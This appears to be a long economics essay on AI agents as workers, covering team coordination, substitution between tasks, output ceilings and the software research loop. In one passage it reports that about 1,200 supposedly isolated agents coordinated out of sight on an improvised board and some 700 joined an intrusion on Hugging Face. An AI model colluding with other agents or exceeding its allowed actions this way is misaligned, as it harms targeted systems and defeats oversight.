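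Large numbers can't always make up for lack of skill, either. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem and a computer can verify the answer, at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed 63 percent of the time. If the chance is zero because the problem needs an idea that the model can't reach, a billion attempts will also fail. And if no automatic check exists, picking the good answer out of a hundred may require judgment that the copies lack. The world's chips could run 1.9 billion agents on a model that needs little compute. Those agents would be a huge workforce for tasks that the model does well, but they wouldn't be equivalent to a smaller number of experts.

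### Experiments with teams of agents

Adding agents to a task can make the result worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents running on the same model and found that performance first rose and then fell as the number grew. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, dropped by 27 percent between one agent and eight, as the agents introduced redundant and conflicting arguments. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so twice as many agents used four times as many tokens.

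Researchers from Google and MIT tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports large gains on tasks that split into parallel parts and losses on tasks where each step depends on the one before. The Decoder reported that results ranged from an 81 percent improvement to a 70 percent decline. Fortune (2025) reported that on financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80 percent better than a single agent, and a team without a coordinator did 57 percent better. The researchers held the token budget constant, so a team had no more computing power than a single agent. The experiment therefore tests how to organize a given amount of AI labor. A larger budget might have reduced some of the losses.

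### The coordination threshold

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that agents' ability to work together, as well as their individual skill, determines when AI transforms the economy. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, calls the solo agent "the wrong economic object" because organizations, not solo agents, compete in markets.

The model separates competence, which raises output per worker in a firm of any size, from coordination, which determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. Suppose a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A weak skill lowers competence disproportionately, so each has a competence of only 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 on both skills is more competent than either person alone but less competent than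 the team. A group of its copies still has a competence of 3, because adding copies doesn't change the average score on either skill.

Coordination sets the size at which output per worker peaks:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

At a coordination score of 0.78, the human average in the example, the best firm size is about seven workers. It rises to 16 or 17 at 0.9 and to 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. A more competent AI that still scores 0.78 on coordination produces more per copy but works best in groups of about seven. By contrast, small improvements in coordination near 1 can suddenly make one giant AI firm the cheapest producer in a large market. This difference could explain why fast progress on tests of individual agents has changed the economy so little to date.

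The figure of seven copies comes from the choice of 1.75 and the assumption that AI coordinates as well as the average person. Imas and colleagues concede that the formula is somewhat ad hoc and describe the results as scenarios, not forecasts. The limit on team size also matters less when work can be divided into separate jobs. With enough such jobs, the 84 million full-time equivalents in the running example could form 12 million teams of seven, each working at its best size. Poor coordination does the most harm on large projects that can't be split up, such as designing a new chip or running a major research program.

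AI could well coordinate better than people. Copies of a model can hand over their complete working state, including whole codebases and everything they have read, while a person can pass on only a summary. The copies also have no careers to protect. One correction to the model can reach every copy, whereas a company has to train its employees one by one. And a firm that runs its agents at many times human speed needs fewer of them at once, so it has less to coordinate.

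Better management may help too. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialize. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that societies of agents may be capable of more than any single model.

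The dispute is over whether agents that can share everything also learn to divide work well. So far they often don't. Imas and colleagues cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, and report that agents in training easily settle into working independently. They also count the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face as a coordination failure. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised board, and some 700 joined an intrusion instead of doing their assigned tasks. But hundreds of agents organized themselves without a manager, which suggests that directing their cooperation may be as hard as getting them to cooperate at all.

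### The running example in effective workers

If an agent produces half as much per hour as a person, the 84 million full-time equivalents in paid work become about 42 million effective workers. That is a large addition compared with the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the US, though the agents would serve customers around the world.

The discount of one half is an assumption. It would fit, for example, an agent that works at a person's pace (s = 1), gets 70 percent of its work right, duplicates a tenth of that, and needs eight minutes of human attention for every hour it runs: 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.13 = 0.5. Checking all the agents' work would then take about 11 million people working full time. If each hour needed 30 minutes of attention instead, the net contribution would fall to 11 million effective workers, and checking would take 42 million people.

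The discount can change the estimate more than uncertainty about the number of chips does. The range for frontier models in paid work was 28 to 144 million full-time equivalents, or 14 to 72 million effective workers if their net output per hour is half a person's. If the count stays at 84 million and net output per hour ranges from a tenth of a person's to the same as a person's, the result is 8 to 84 million. Agents that work much faster than people on tasks a computer can check could exceed the top of that range. On work like the tasks Epoch AI tested, where somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes, even the bottom may be too high.

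## Estimating output when AI does only some tasks

If all 42 million effective workers in the running example served American customers, they would add roughly 40 percent to the country's supply of knowledge work. Output would rise by much less, because an economy also needs people to lay bricks, drive vans and look after the sick. How much it rises depends on cognitive work's share of the economy and on how well more of it can make up for a shortage of everything else.

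### Two kinds of work

A firm that builds houses might spend a third of its budget on design, permits and bookkeeping, which AI agents can do, and the rest on construction, which they can't. If σ were zero, a thousand extra sets of plans would lead to no extra houses. In practice σ is somewhat higher, because designers with more time can choose parts that need no cutting on site, and schedulers can keep crews from waiting for one another.

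The usual formula for a whole economy is

output multiple = (s × x^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here x is the factor by which AI multiplies the supply of some tasks, and s is those tasks' share of all costs beforehand. The supply of every other task stays the same. When σ is 1, the formula becomes x^s.

For cognitive work, one third is a reasonable value of s. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach it by assuming that labor receives about two thirds of GDP and that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, report that 62.4 percent of American workers have management, professional, sales or office jobs. With labor earning 60 percent of income, s is about 37 percent. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's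 *Consequences of Automating Remote Work*, used an AI model to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that people could do 34 percent of them remotely. The three figures measure different things (pay, jobs and tasks), so their agreement is partly luck.

### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that the activities whose productivity rises fastest often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming once made up most of many countries' output. Machines then made food cheap, people bought only somewhat more of it, and farming is now 1 to 2 percent of US GDP. Spending moved to services like teaching and nursing, where productivity rises slowly. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude from this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

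The Baumol effect occurs only when σ is below 1, so that the price of the plentiful good falls faster than its quantity rises. Epoch AI gives the counterexample of British textiles, which grew into a key industry during the Industrial Revolution because powered looms made cloth cheap.

Aghion and his coauthors turned Baumol's observation about industries into a model of tasks, in which people do each task until a machine can take it over. An earlier model, published by Joseph Zeira in 1998, had a σ of 1. It implied that continuing automation should steadily raise both the growth rate and capital's share of income, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. With σ below 1, each newly automated task gives machines a larger part of the economy, but as machines accumulate, what they produce gets cheaper and its share of spending falls. In one of the simulations, machines take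 over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and people keep earning about two thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks approaches zero. The share of tasks that machines do can therefore be very different from their share of the economy.

Jones and Tonetti's model adds productivity levels for people and machines, which vary by task and over time. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so whichever is cheaper does all of it, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is low.

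### The running example

With s at one third, the formula gives these multiples of initial output:

| Supply of cognitive work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as much | 1.09 | 1.105 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Twice as much | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| 10 times as much | 1.19 | 1.43 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 times as much | 1.19 | 1.49 | 4.6 | 25 |

The 40 percent increase in the running example raises output by about 9 percent if σ is 0.3, 10.5 percent if it is 0.5, and 12 percent if it is 1, so the choice of σ doesn't change this estimate much. For a small increase in any input, the gain is close to the percentage increase times the input's share of costs, which here is a third of 40 percent, or about 13 percent. σ affects only how quickly returns diminish as the increase gets larger.

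Other inputs matter more at this scale. At σ = 0.5, the output gain rises from 2.5 percent at the low end of the range, 8 million effective workers, to 18 percent at the high end, 84 million. Assuming that every agent serves American customers also raises the estimate, since the same 42 million workers would be a much smaller addition to the world's knowledge work.

Korinek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route, starting from cost savings instead of numbers of workers. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's tasks (weighted by pay), people use it for 40 percent of the work in those tasks, and it cuts the cost of that work by 0.45 log points, or about 36 percent. Multiplying by labor's share of income gives the rise in productivity:

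0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The exact solution of their model is 2.9 percent, so this shortcut, which doesn't use σ, is nearly right. GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, mainly because automation draws in more capital.

When cognitive work increases a hundredfold, the effect on output depends most on σ. Output rises by a fifth if σ is 0.3 and nearly fivefold if it is 1. When σ is 0.3, almost all of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in cognitive work. The billions of cheap agents that the world's chips might run could therefore raise output a great deal or very little, depending on σ, and today's modest quantities of AI labor provide little evidence of its value.

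Spending on cognitive work gives an earlier clue to σ than output does. After the 40 percent increase, cognitive work's share of total costs falls from 33 percent to 19 percent if σ is 0.3, stays at 33 percent if σ is 1, and rises to 39 percent if σ is 4. So if AI use boomed while the share of spending on the work it does shrank, that would be a sign of low σ, even though the boom might look like a transformation of the economy from inside the AI industry.

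### The ceiling

Suppose AI labor becomes unlimited. If σ is below 1, the exponent on x is negative, so as x grows the first term in the formula shrinks to nothing. Only the other tasks are left, and output can't rise above

ceiling = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

times its initial level. With s at one third and σ at 0.3, this is 1.5^0.43, or 1.19. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 19 percent, once. (Jones and Tonetti, who derive the formula, print 18.) Software alone makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and an infinite supply of it would add 2 percent to output if σ is 0.5 and less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. If σ is 1 or more there is no ceiling, and an infinite supply of even one task would mean infinite output. Jones and Tonetti treat that absurd result as a reason to think σ is below 1.

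These small numbers depend on the assumption that the supply of every other task stays fixed, which means that the people who used to do the cognitive work don't move to other tasks. In the house-building firm, agents draw all the plans and the former designers don't work.

Now let them move. The displaced workers, with the equipment they used, are a third of the economy's resources. If they are just as productive in the remaining tasks as the people already there, the resources in those tasks rise from two thirds of the total to all of it, a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s) = 1.5. Output at the ceiling is proportional to what the remaining tasks produce, so it rises by the same factor again. Multiplying the two gives the same expression with a larger exponent:

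ceiling with free movement = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

For the same s and σ, the gain is now 78 percent instead of 19 percent. Even at σ = 0, where extra plans are useless, turning the designers into builders would produce 50 percent more houses. The larger exponent also appears in an appendix to Jones and Tonetti's paper, in a simplified case where automation concentrates a fixed number of workers on fewer tasks.

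The 78 percent gain is an upper bound because it assumes that lawyers can become competent nurses at once and office buildings can become hospitals. In normal times, according to Korinek and colleagues, only about one in seven unemployed people who find work switches between cognitive jobs and all others. If half the displaced resources moved, the gain would be about 49 percent. It would be 48 percent if all the displaced workers took up other human tasks but the economy's machines produced no more than before.

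Movement matters more as AI takes over a larger part of the economy:

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, free movement | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, free movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Three quarters | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

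In the last row, letting workers move freely between tasks multiplies the ceiling by 20, while raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 with nobody moving multiplies it by less than 6. Whether a displaced analyst can learn to rewire a house may therefore matter as much as σ, the focus of much of the debate about weak links. The table also shows that once agents are plentiful in the tasks they can do, running more of them adds almost nothing to output, while extending the list of tasks adds a lot.

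### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti looked for the same pattern in American data by asking how much of the growth in total factor productivity came from machines taking over human tasks. Productivity growth in this sense is the part of output growth that additional labor and capital don't explain, and it averaged 1.2 percent a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023.

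In one sense the answer is none. A firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so on the day of the switch it saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine goes on improving and the person, at that particular task, mostly doesn't. A graduate today, without a computer, probably inverts a matrix about as fast as a graduate of 1950. In the model, productivity growth is therefore

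baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything unrelated to automation, such as a better allocation of resources.

To estimate the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start from a standard measure of labor's productivity, which grew 2.3 percent a year. Part of that growth comes from automation. As machines take over tasks, the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so the measure rises even if nobody gets better at any of them. They estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, this concentration accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7 = 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the measure's total growth. The baseline is then at most −0.1 percent a year. For machines to explain the rest, they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage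 points a year faster than people did.

The paper then estimates what would have happened if the list of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their actual rates. Machines would have kept getting better at the same tasks, but the Baumol effect would have shrunk those tasks' share of the economy almost to zero, so further improvement would hardly have mattered. The economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth. Freezing the list in 1987 would have reduced productivity growth over the following 30 years by 57 percent in carmaking, 50 percent in both retail trade and software, and 20 percent in computer manufacturing.

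This historical calculation supports the same conclusion as the table. It holds inventors' progress at its historical rate, but if automation had been banned in 1950, they would have put their effort into helping people do the remaining tasks. The calculation therefore doesn't forecast what such a ban would have done.

The 87 percent figure also depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5. A figure above 100 percent would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The figure rises with σ because each automated task then accounts for more of the growth in labor's measured productivity, which leaves a more negative baseline.

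The timing of automation matters even more, but no statistical agency records when machines took over each task. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They first had the tool list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. Then they asked it to estimate, at roughly ten-year intervals, what percentage of each task machines did. The estimated average for private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

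Jones and Tonetti call this step "heroic", and they plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Nearly all productivity growth could then have come from the baseline, and the paper gives no figure for the growth lost to a freeze in automation. The conclusion that automation drove most growth therefore holds only if ChatGPT's estimates of past automation in factories and offices are accurate to well within a factor of two.

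The answer has also changed between versions. In another draft, Jones and Tonetti wrote that a freeze in 1950 would have eliminated "essentially all" productivity growth, and they put the advantage of machines at 5 points or more. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, reports that automation accounts for around half of past growth. The March draft, which gives the 87 percent figure, has a note on its title page that the numbers may change. Automation probably contributed a large part of growth, but an estimate for AI shouldn't rely on the precise percentage.

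### Evidence on σ

Estimates of σ range from almost zero to nearly 13, largely because they describe different pairs of things. Many of the estimates below come from Barnett's article or from *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply that disputes his choice of σ.

| What substitutes for what | Value of σ | Cited or estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that industries buy from one another | Near 0 | *Comment on Barnett (2025)* |
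| AI-written code and human effort at the next stage | 0.25 | Demirer and colleagues |
| Capital and labor | 0.3 to 0.7 | Jones and Tonetti |
| Three broad groups of occupations | 0.5 | Korinek and colleagues |
| Products of different industries, for consumers | 0.9 | *Comment on Barnett (2025)* |
| Workers with and without higher skills | 1 to 4 | Epoch AI |
| Remote and in-person work during the pandemic | 12.9 | Epoch AI |

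Barnett's highest figure, 12.9, comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and some of that fall came from people who stopped working. He argues that GDP should have fallen far more if in-person work were essential. He got the figure by fitting the formula to the data, and advised taking it with "a huge grain of salt".

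That advice is sound. The reply points out that the work that moved online was the work best suited to it, so the episode is weak evidence about surgeons, cleaners and firefighters, who kept going in. Government stimulus also held up output. Barnett himself raises another explanation, that many people who worked in an office before the pandemic were already doing work that could be done remotely. An accountant who does the same accounts at home hasn't replaced an in-person task with a remote one. This explanation would make s larger without helping us estimate σ. Barnett replies that a large s would also produce large gains. The table of ceilings partly supports him, but with s at one half, σ at 0.3 and nobody moving, the ceiling is still only 1.35.

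The estimates for skilled and unskilled workers have a firmer basis, a review of 682 estimates from 72 studies. Most lie between 1 and 3, and Barnett reports that correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favor certain results) raises the likely value to about 4. But these studies compare kinds of worker, and workers can change what they do. A graduate can wait tables, and an experienced clerk can take over part of a manager's job. An economy may therefore replace one kind of worker with another quite easily while still needing every task done, including tasks an AI agent can't switch to, such as lifting a patient.

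Jones and Tonetti base their low value of σ on estimates of substitution between capital and labor. They cite a review of many studies that favors 0.3, and more recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. Because firms can replace labor with capital partly by automating new tasks, capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. The estimates are therefore an upper limit on σ between tasks, and the paper uses 0.3. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns the tasks that machines do and the tasks that people do. The estimates don't directly measure how easily cognitive work substitutes for physical work, which is the substitution that matters for AI agents. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which comes from an estimate across three broad occupation groups, and note that other studies of occupations find values above 1.

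The history of computers, the technology most like AI, offers more direct evidence of the Baumol effect. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as the computers people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. The share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

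Computing's share of income has fallen by less than a third since 2000, however, which is surprisingly little. If σ is 0.3, a tenfold fall in a task's price should shrink its share of spending to about a fifth of its earlier level, and the price of computing has fallen by much more than tenfold. Either σ is closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti assume, or computers kept taking over new tasks, each of which brought new spending. Their account of automation favors the second explanation. Under either one, AI would raise output more than it would with a fixed list of tasks and a σ of 0.3.

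For estimates covering the next few years, a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 is a sensible range, because firms have little time to reorganize and the relevant estimates are mostly low. Over decades, the range should be wider and probably higher. But Jones and Tonetti may be moving toward a lower value. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a critical review from July 2026, quotes a σ of 0.2 from their paper. That would lower the ceiling on the output gain from unlimited cognitive work, with nobody moving, to 11 percent.

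### Ways around a scarce task

The formula assumes an economy always combines its tasks in the same way, but people reorganize work in response to shortages. When doctors couldn't see patients in person during the pandemic, many saw them by video. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, expects AI to lead to much more of this, because the rewards for improving a task rise as it becomes a bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, and nobody can aim research at the scarce ones. Coey also objects that their model assigns each task either to people or to machines, whereas AI may help people do the scarce tasks faster.

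Inventors have always had a reason to go after whatever was scarce, so estimates of σ from long periods of data already include some of their success. When they succeed, they often do it by automating the task, which appears in the calculation as a larger s, and the economy then runs into the next scarce task. Redesign may also lower quality in ways that output statistics miss, as Barnett concedes about medicine by video. Coey's point about joint work is harder to answer. If an electrician with an AI assistant finishes two jobs in the time of one, the supply of a supposedly fixed task has doubled. At a given σ, doubling the supply of *all* the remaining tasks would double the ceiling. Coey grants that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to model.

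Buyers can also avoid a scarce task by choosing different products. If legal advice, software and films become almost free while plumbing gets expensive, people may buy more of those products and keep their old bathrooms. Their ability to do this is more limited if the cheap products also require scarce work. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* shows this with a model of two industries, accounting and bricklaying, that each use both remote and in-person work. Customers switch between the two products very easily, so the economy-wide σ starts at about 10. If it stayed at 10, a thousandfold increase in remote work would multiply output by 300.

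But σ falls as remote work gets cheaper. Remote work can hardly replace in-person work within each industry, so both industries spend more and more of their budgets on the in-person part, and the overall σ eventually drops below 1. In one version, where accounting needs very little in-person work, customers shift almost entirely to accounting and output still rises 50-fold. In another, where accounting needs more in-person work, output stops at 2.3 times its initial level. Both versions start with practically the same σ, so you couldn't distinguish them using data from before the change. A σ measured from small changes, whether high or low, is therefore an unreliable guide to the effect of a hundredfold increase in AI labor. It would be more useful to know whether there are products that people want in large quantities and that need almost no physical work.

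Even with his most pessimistic σ, 0.5, Barnett finds that automating remote work could double US GDP. In the ceiling formula, with s at 34 percent and no workers changing jobs, unlimited remote work multiplies output by about 1.5. Barnett also assumes that half of the displaced workers move to in-person tasks, which increases in-person work by a quarter and raises the multiple to 1.9. His pessimistic case is closer to Jones and Tonetti's 19 percent than it appears, because the whole difference comes from using a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3 and letting people change jobs.

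The third way around a scarce task is to automate it. Jones and Tonetti list work that they expect people to go on doing for at least several decades, including calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, arguing that AI now learns skills that transfer between tasks and that robots are held back mainly by ordinary hardware engineering. σ would still matter once people were no longer the bottleneck, contrary to the review's argument, because the formula applies to any scarce input and the review itself expects limits such as energy to remain. However, an economy can produce more energy, which it can't do with human workers.

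Theory doesn't settle whether automation outweighs the Baumol effect. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve at a task by collecting data from doing it. Automation in that model spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect even when tasks complement one another, so machines' share of income rises. In Aghion and colleagues' model, either effect can be stronger depending on the speed of automation, and they say economists know too little about that speed.

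The disagreement then comes down to how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. If they keep automating 1.7 percent of those tasks a year, half of today's remaining tasks will still be human in about 40 years. At 4.2 percent, the rate that Jones and Tonetti find for computer manufacturing, it takes about 16 years, and at ten times the historical rate only four. Their data can't show whether AI has changed the pace, since the series end between 2017 and 2023, before companies began using agents much. In Epoch AI's tests of finished work, the best agents still fall short of an employee's standard on most tasks, which suggests that the faster rates haven't arrived across the economy. Those results could look quite different within a year or two.

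## Putting AI workers into research

The estimates of output so far have held A, the stock of ideas, fixed. An agent that can do research adds to that stock. The standard equation for how fast it grows is

growth of ideas = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the yearly percentage growth of A. R is research effort, counted in effective researchers, and δ is a constant that converts effort into growth. λ is the duplication parameter, which is below 1 if researchers repeat one another's work. β is idea difficulty. If β is 3 and the stock of ideas doubles, the same researchers produce an eighth of the previous percentage growth, because 2^3 is 8. If β were zero, a fixed staff could keep ideas growing at the same rate forever.

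A can stand for everything an economy knows or for the knowledge in one field, such as how to run AI models efficiently. β can differ greatly between the two, and the case for a runaway acceleration in AI depends on β being much lower for AI software than for the economy as a whole.

### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the best-known evidence that β is above zero. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required an ever-growing research effort. AI research has the same problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two early gains, removing duplicated text from training data and finding a better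 balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Researchers can make each of those discoveries only once.

We can infer the ratio of λ to β from steady past growth, but not either value separately. If research effort grows 3 percent a year and ideas grow 1 percent, then λ = 1 with β = 3 and λ = 0.5 with β = 1.5 fit equally well. Jones's accounting of US growth implies a similar ratio of about one third, since he attributes 0.3 percentage points of annual growth to population growth, and the US population has grown by roughly 1 percent a year. The calculations below use λ = 1 and β = 3. A lower λ with the same ratio gives the same long-run results, but growth responds less, and more slowly, to a sudden change in effort.

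### One large increase or steady doubling

Suppose the number of researchers has been growing 3 percent a year, which sustains 1 percent growth in ideas. AI then multiplies research effort by ten, once, after which effort again grows 3 percent a year.

| Years after the increase | Growth of ideas, percent a year | Ideas, relative to no increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
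| 50 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Long run | 1.0 | 2.2 |

With ten times as many researchers, growth jumps to ten times its old rate, then loses most of the gain within a decade. The extra researchers find ideas faster, but each discovery makes the next one harder. Growth returns to normal once research is ten times as hard as it would have been without them, which happens when the stock of ideas is 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times as large. The level effect is therefore little more than a doubling, most of it spread over half a century.

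If effort instead doubles every year, its continuous growth rate is 69 percent, and ideas can grow at a third of that, about 23 percent a year. Starting from 1 percent, growth would take about four and a half years to get halfway to the new rate.

AI computing capacity has lately more than doubled every year, but that doesn't make this second case a forecast, because R also includes human researchers. AI's growth rate has little effect on R while people do most of the work. If AI supplies 1 percent of research effort and doubles every year, total effort grows by only 1 percent in the first year, and AI takes nearly seven years to match the human contribution. The number of chips also has to keep growing, which requires continued funding.

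### Research tasks that only people can do

The doubling case also assumes that an AI researcher can do every part of the job. An agent that writes code and reads papers may still be unable to recruit patients for a trial or judge which odd result deserves a year's work. Tadepalli derives the most that research capacity can reach if AI can do a share α of the tasks and its labor is unlimited:

ceiling = (1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

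times what the human researchers could do alone. It has the same form as the ceiling on output when displaced workers can move freely, because here too people leave the automated tasks and concentrate on the rest. Free movement is a more reasonable assumption inside a research team than across an economy. A scientist who no longer has to write code can spend the time designing experiments.

With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90 percent. His formula also gives the capacity for limited amounts of AI labor:

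| AI labor, relative to human researchers | Research capacity, half the tasks automated | Research capacity, 90 percent automated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 |

The two columns hardly differ while AI labor is scarce. Once it is plentiful, a research organization that can give AI only half its tasks gains almost nothing from more agents. The research equation reduces these gains further. At λ = 1 and β = 3, a one-time rise to the ceiling eventually multiplies ideas by 1.8 if AI can do half the tasks and by 7.2 if it can do 90 percent.

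Nobody has measured σ between research tasks. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects growth, which draws on estimates for capital and labor. If σ is 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy, the ceilings fall from 6 and 370 to 2.7 and 27.

### The software loop

In the software loop, discoveries in AI research can increase the number of AI researchers, who can then make more discoveries. For example, software that does the same work with half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Discoveries in most other fields don't create more researchers.

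*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the mathematics for the case where agents do all the research. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software. Research effort is then the number of chips multiplied by A, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts that product into the research equation in place of R:

growth of efficiency = δ × chips^λ × A^(λ − β)

With a fixed number of chips, growth speeds up if the ratio λ/β, the return to research, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. The ratio for the whole economy is one third, and at that value the loop could not sustain itself. Doubling efficiency would double the research effort but make further progress eight times as hard, so the next doubling would take four times as long.

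Estimates of the return for software are mostly higher. In a 2025 report on whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli lists this range beside other published estimates, whose central values run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. His own estimate is 1.07. The next table shows what these returns imply if λ is 1, agents do all the research, the chips stay the same and the first doubling of efficiency takes nine months.

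| Return to research | Where the value comes from | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Low end of Tadepalli's interval | 2.3 | 2,700 years |
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 1.15 | 15 years |
| 1.00 | Threshold | 1.00 | 7.5 years |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's central estimate | 0.96 | 6.2 years |
| 1.89 | Language models | 0.72 | 2.6 years |
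| 2.52 | High end of Tadepalli's interval | 0.66 | 2.2 years |
| 4.00 | High end of Eth and Davidson's range | 0.59 | 1.8 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain. In the very long run, growth accelerates if the return is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, but for the first decade a return of 1.07 looks much like steady exponential growth. In practice, the difference between 1.07 and 1.89 matters more than the difference between 0.99 and 1.07. A λ below 1 would move every row closer to steady growth.

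The fastest rows are unrealistic because a new model needs time to train and test. With a return of 4, the tenth doubling would take less than three days. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that capabilities can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the loop, approaches zero. Growth can also stay faster than exponential forever without reaching such a date. Software efficiency presumably has an upper limit too, so even a correct estimate of the return would apply only for a while.

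### Two conditions for a self-sustaining loop

This version of the loop assumes that enough poor researchers are equivalent to one excellent one. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students could then outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work each chip supplies. For the loop to sustain itself with fixed chips and a fixed human staff, both have to improve fast enough.

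If only efficiency improves, AI labor becomes abundant for the tasks it can already do. Research capacity then approaches the ceiling set by the tasks that still need humans, an example of the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, agents can do more kinds of work, but the same chips must be divided among them. The total supply of AI labor doesn't grow, and a fixed research workforce can't keep up as ideas get harder to find. Long-run progress therefore depends on whichever of efficiency and capability improves more slowly.

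Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The return for efficiency is

growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both are continuous yearly rates, so the work each chip supplies has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort has therefore made AI slightly more than twice as efficient, which is barely enough to supply the next doubling of research effort.

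The 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI performance would give a return of about 3, but part of that fall comes from things other than better software, such as the extra training that companies do to make small models cheap to run. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate from *The Price of Progress*, which removes the effect of better hardware and finds a 3.2-fold gain a year on doctoral-level science questions. The other half of the weight goes to three estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for training has fallen.

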